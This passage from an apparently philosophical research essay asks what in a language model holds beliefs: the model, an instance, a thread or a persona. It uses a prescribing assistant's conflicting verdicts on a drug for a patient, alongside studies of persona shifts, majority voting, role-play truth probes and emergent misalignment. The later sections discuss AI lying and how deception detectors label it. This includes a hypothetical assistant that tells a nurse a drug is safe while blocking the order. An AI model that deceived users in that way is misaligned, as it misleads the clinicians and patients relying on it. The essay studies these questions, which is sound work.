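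This matters less for a finished conclusion than for a plan, because the new model can read "M is not safe for Ana" in the transcript. But the new model can read the conclusion without holding it, and might repeat it only because the transcript presents it as something the assistant has already said. Researchers could check by showing the new model the same derivation as somebody else's work and asking whether it is sound.

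Congdon points out that someone could alternate between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the scale of single tokens. His example shows that coherent text is weak evidence of one continuing believer, but an ordinary conversation, in which one model builds on its own earlier computations, could still have such a believer.

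### Personas as believers

A model can also change character in the middle of a conversation. Researchers have found directions in models' activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. They can strengthen or weaken a trait by steering along its vector. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 kinds of character, including an analyst and a ghost. The resulting activations differed mainly in how far each character was from the helpful assistant that post-training produces.

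Some users report that a new being, often one that says it is conscious, has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Chalmers calls this character Aura. When Lu and colleagues ran such a conversation, the model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant's usual range, and keeping them within that range prevented the Aura-like behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the numbers that Qwen 3 32B had stored for its own earlier replies in a conversation of this kind. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it.

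Beckmann and Butlin use this research to propose two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation, so a shift from the assistant to Aura replaces one mind with another. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a persona's behaviour. The helpful assistant would then be a single mind active in many conversations at once.

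The instance-persona view has an awkward consequence for conclusions. Suppose the assistant concludes that M is unsafe for Ana and then gradually turns into Aura. Aura can draw on everything the model computed as the assistant, so on this view it is a new mind that starts with a conclusion another mind reached. People don't usually describe personality changes this way. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but nobody takes this to mean that a new person had acquired Gage's memories.

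The model-persona view requires personas that have definite boundaries and recur from one conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three: the assistant, an "evil" persona and perhaps Aura. If characters instead blend into one another, there is no clear answer to how many minds a model contains.

### Monday's answer and Tuesday's

These views describe the two conversations about Ana in different ways.

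| Who or what holds the conclusion | What happened on Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|
| The model | One believer contradicted itself, or has no settled belief about M |
| The instance | Two believers disagreed |
| The thread | Two believers disagreed, even if several models took part in each conversation |
| The instance-persona | Two believers disagreed, and a change of persona in either conversation would add another |
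| The model-persona | One believer, the helpful assistant, reached opposite conclusions in two places |

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case, in which two users give the same persona conflicting but credible reports of a recent event. On the model-persona view, one mind may then believe both p and not-p. They reply that such a mind has many independent branches, and that differences in belief between branches are no stranger than changes in a person's beliefs from year to year. Different experiences explain the differences in both cases.

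That reply works when the users supply different evidence, but the carer and the nurse supplied the same records. Monday's reasoning differed from Tuesday's only by chance, as in Smolin and Wilder's repeated runs on the same case. If a doctor read the same file on two days, reached opposite conclusions and could not say what had changed, her colleagues would doubt that she had a view about M.

Views on which there are two believers have the opposite problem, because they imply too readily that the assistant was not inconsistent. A pharmacist who learns of the two answers has reason to stop relying on the assistant, and hearing that each believer was consistent would not reassure her.

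For a conclusion about one patient, the instance is still the best candidate, because the premises, the derivation and whatever the assistant does as a result are all in that conversation. But the model should give the same answer about a general claim, such as one about kidneys, in every conversation, and it is fair to hold the model or its usual persona to that. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer, and that language models may contain several kinds of mind.

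### What does the most common answer show?

Asking a model the same question many times and treating the most common answer as its belief may not avoid the problem. Engineers use such votes to improve accuracy, a method called self-consistency. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes querying one model repeatedly as, in effect, convening a panel of advisers. But a panel can reach a combination of verdicts that none of its members accepts.

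Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in groups. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) illustrates it with three climate experts. Most think that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain level by 2050, and most think that if this happens, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. Yet most deny that the ocean will be ice-free, although each expert's own judgements are consistent.

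This example applies List and Pettit's result about groups to repeated samples from one model. As before, A is the rule about kidneys and B is the claim that the kidneys clear M. C is the conclusion that M is unsafe for Ana. The assistant considers her case in three separate runs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Run 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Run 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
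| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The assistant is consistent in every run, since it rejects C only where it also rejects a premise. Across runs, however, its most common answers are to accept A, accept B and reject C, which is inconsistent because A and B together imply C. Anyone who infers the model's beliefs from these majority answers will attribute to it a combination that the assistant did not hold in any run.

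The verdict also depends on which question a researcher asks. If she asks only whether M is unsafe for Ana, the most common answer is no, but if she asks about the two premises, the most common answers together imply that M is unsafe for her.

Let a, b and c be the shares of runs in which the assistant accepts A, B and C. If it accepts C whenever it accepts both premises, then

c ≥ a + b − 1.

This has the same form as the earlier inequality for probabilities. In the table, a and b are both 2/3, so c can be as low as 1/3. A majority for C is guaranteed only if a + b is more than 1.5, for example if the assistant accepts each premise in more than 75 per cent of runs. With ten premises, it would have to accept each in more than 95 per cent of runs. A majority vote can therefore reject the conclusion of a long argument even when the model nearly always accepts each premise.

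Dietrich and List also describe voting on whole sets of answers instead of one question at a time. Suppose that in thirteen runs the assistant accepts A, B and C five times, only A four times, and only B four times. The most common set is A, B and C, which is consistent. But the assistant rejects C in eight runs, so it would be odd to say that the model believes C.

Averaging does not always restore consistency either. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts each estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output, and each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which give a total of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. The mean estimates do not multiply correctly either.

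Reporting the share of runs in which the assistant accepted each statement is safer. The assistant can accept each premise in two thirds of its runs and the conclusion in one third without contradiction. The contradiction arises only when someone treats each majority as a belief. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* similarly notes that scoring only the majority's position discards the distribution of votes.

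A committee that discovers such a conflict can meet again and give up a premise, but separate runs of a model cannot, because the assistant has no access in one run to what it wrote in another. Software could collect the answers and ask the model to resolve the conflict, and the result would be a conclusion reached in one further conversation. Without that step, the vote is a statistic about many conversations, and it is a good guide to belief only when nearly all of them agree on the premises as well as the conclusion.

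### Does a model believe what its character says?

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the believer is the character that emerges between a user and a language model. They compare this with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do from what the queen wants, but he can predict it equally well from what Roberta wants and how she understands her part, and this also works when Roberta stops playing. So the game has only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's.

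Keeling and Street think language models differ because there is no player behind the character. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside dialogues even a single model often produces text that nobody could predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The character is therefore the simplest thing to credit with beliefs, and these can last through the conversation whichever machines produce it. On this view, the assistant that talked to Ana's carer on Monday really believed that M was unsafe.

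Researchers can look for something like a player by checking whether a model still treats a claim as false while its character asserts it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical figures from past eras. For each persona, they compared false claims that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

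They induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B by four methods:

- Prompting, with standing instructions that described the character, its era and the limits of its knowledge.
- Examples in the context, consisting of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life.
- Light fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training, which used a written account of the character's voice and outlook and then the model's own descriptions of itself in that character.

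For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured the models' internal response with truth probes, scaled so that an average false statement scored 0 and an average true one scored 1. They also inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They asked other questions to test whether the model would use the claim in further reasoning. The results for Llama were as follows.

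| Method | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the emergent misalignment results, the probe change applies to falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, while the two percentages cover a wider range of statements.

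Prompting made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed how the model represented the claims. Prompted models defended the claims even less often than lightly fine-tuned ones. Lightly fine-tuned models defended claims that were both true and accepted at the time in 64.9 per cent of cases, so they did not give in to every challenge. When they gave up a false claim, they often stayed in character. For example, a model playing Darwin might admit to being wrong about the ether and still talk like Darwin.

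An observer who knew only Darwin's opinions would have predicted these retractions badly, and would have done better by assuming that something with modern knowledge was playing Darwin. Similar evidence led Keeling and Street to credit Roberta, and not the queen, with a mind. They could reply that the usual assistant character is playing Darwin, so the believer is still a character. Beckmann and Butlin draw a similar line between shallow roles such as Darwin and deeper personas such as the assistant. Either way, a conclusion that a model reaches while playing a prompted role is poor evidence of what it believes.

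Character training had a deeper effect. On Llama, the false claims moved towards the true end of the scale for all 15 personas, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training. The internal change was smaller and less clear on Qwen. Emergent misalignment changed the probe scores most, even compared with character models trained on the same amount of data.

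The defence rates are only a rough measure of belief, because the challenge contained no evidence. The Llama model with emergent misalignment defended ordinary true statements only 35 per cent of the time. It probably still believed the ones it failed to defend, so some of its retractions must reflect pressure rather than disbelief.

Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may measure how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than belief. The probes were trained on plain statements of fact, whereas old scientific errors are false but sound plausible. Such errors scored 0.43 on Llama after light fine-tuning, but they had scored almost as high before it. A claim's score did help to predict whether a model would defend it, but only weakly. As the score rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the defence rate rose from about 7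 to 27 per cent.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B the text of conversations in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious, or that it is a god. A probe classed factual answers about these topics as factual at the start of the conversation but as non-factual by the end, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. Explicitly fictional stories had much less effect.

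Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change of belief. Beckmann and Butlin cite the same study as evidence that what a model represents as true depends on its persona. The swings in the argument support the role-play interpretation, because people don't normally change their beliefs whenever it is their opponent's turn to speak. The gradual reversal in the other conversations fits either interpretation.

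The prompted personas of Sturgeon and colleagues may have changed the probes so little because the model had not already been arguing for the claims, although the two studies also used different models and questions. If a prescribing assistant has spent twenty messages arguing that M is safe for Ana, that claim might get a high truth reading because the assistant has been defending it. Researchers could test this by asking the assistant to argue the opposite for a few messages. If the reading reverses, it depended on which side the assistant was arguing.

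### Lies, role-play and changed beliefs

To lie is to say something one believes is false. If the nurse finds out about Monday's answer, she may accuse the assistant of lying to her on Tuesday. The accusation makes sense if the model is the believer and still believed on Tuesday that M was unsafe. If each instance is a separate believer, Tuesday's instance never held that belief, and at worst it made a mistake.

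Researchers who build lie detectors for AI models face the same question when they label their examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that experimenters often find out what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same thing in another. If the model then says something different, they label the statement as deceptive or knowingly false. But the new context may have changed the model's belief or led it to play a role.

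Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The researchers think the instructions had changed its belief about its identity, so it was not lying. MASK, a test of honesty, includes scenarios such as one where a model plays a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the president. In these scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its posture and steady voice as if writing fiction. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always said that it was Gemini.

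Gemini's training to follow its standing instructions could also explain the Qwen result. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. But keeping up an identity is not enough to show belief, because the models that Sturgeon and colleagues prompted kept their characters' names while hardly changing how they represented the characters' mistaken claims.

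A model sometimes gives a false answer without trying to mislead. In one test, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter was apparently a way to refuse while still following the format instruction. A test that counts every wrong answer as deception would include this case, even though the model told the user what it was doing.

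Asking a model to stop role-playing can help distinguish role-play from a changed belief, but it is less useful for detecting lies, since a model that is lying may continue to do so. Training a false belief into a model first does not solve the problem either, because researchers must still check whether the model believes it in the context they are testing.

Smith and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive is an action that contradicts what the speaker has said. A chatbot that only writes text has few chances to act this way, but a prescribing assistant has many. Suppose it tells the nurse that M is safe for Ana and, in the same conversation, blocks an order for M and warns the pharmacist that M would harm Ana. The nurse would then have much better grounds for suspecting a lie than Monday's answer gave her, because the statement and the actions came from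 the same instance. If the assistant instead approved the order, a mistake or a change of belief would be more likely.
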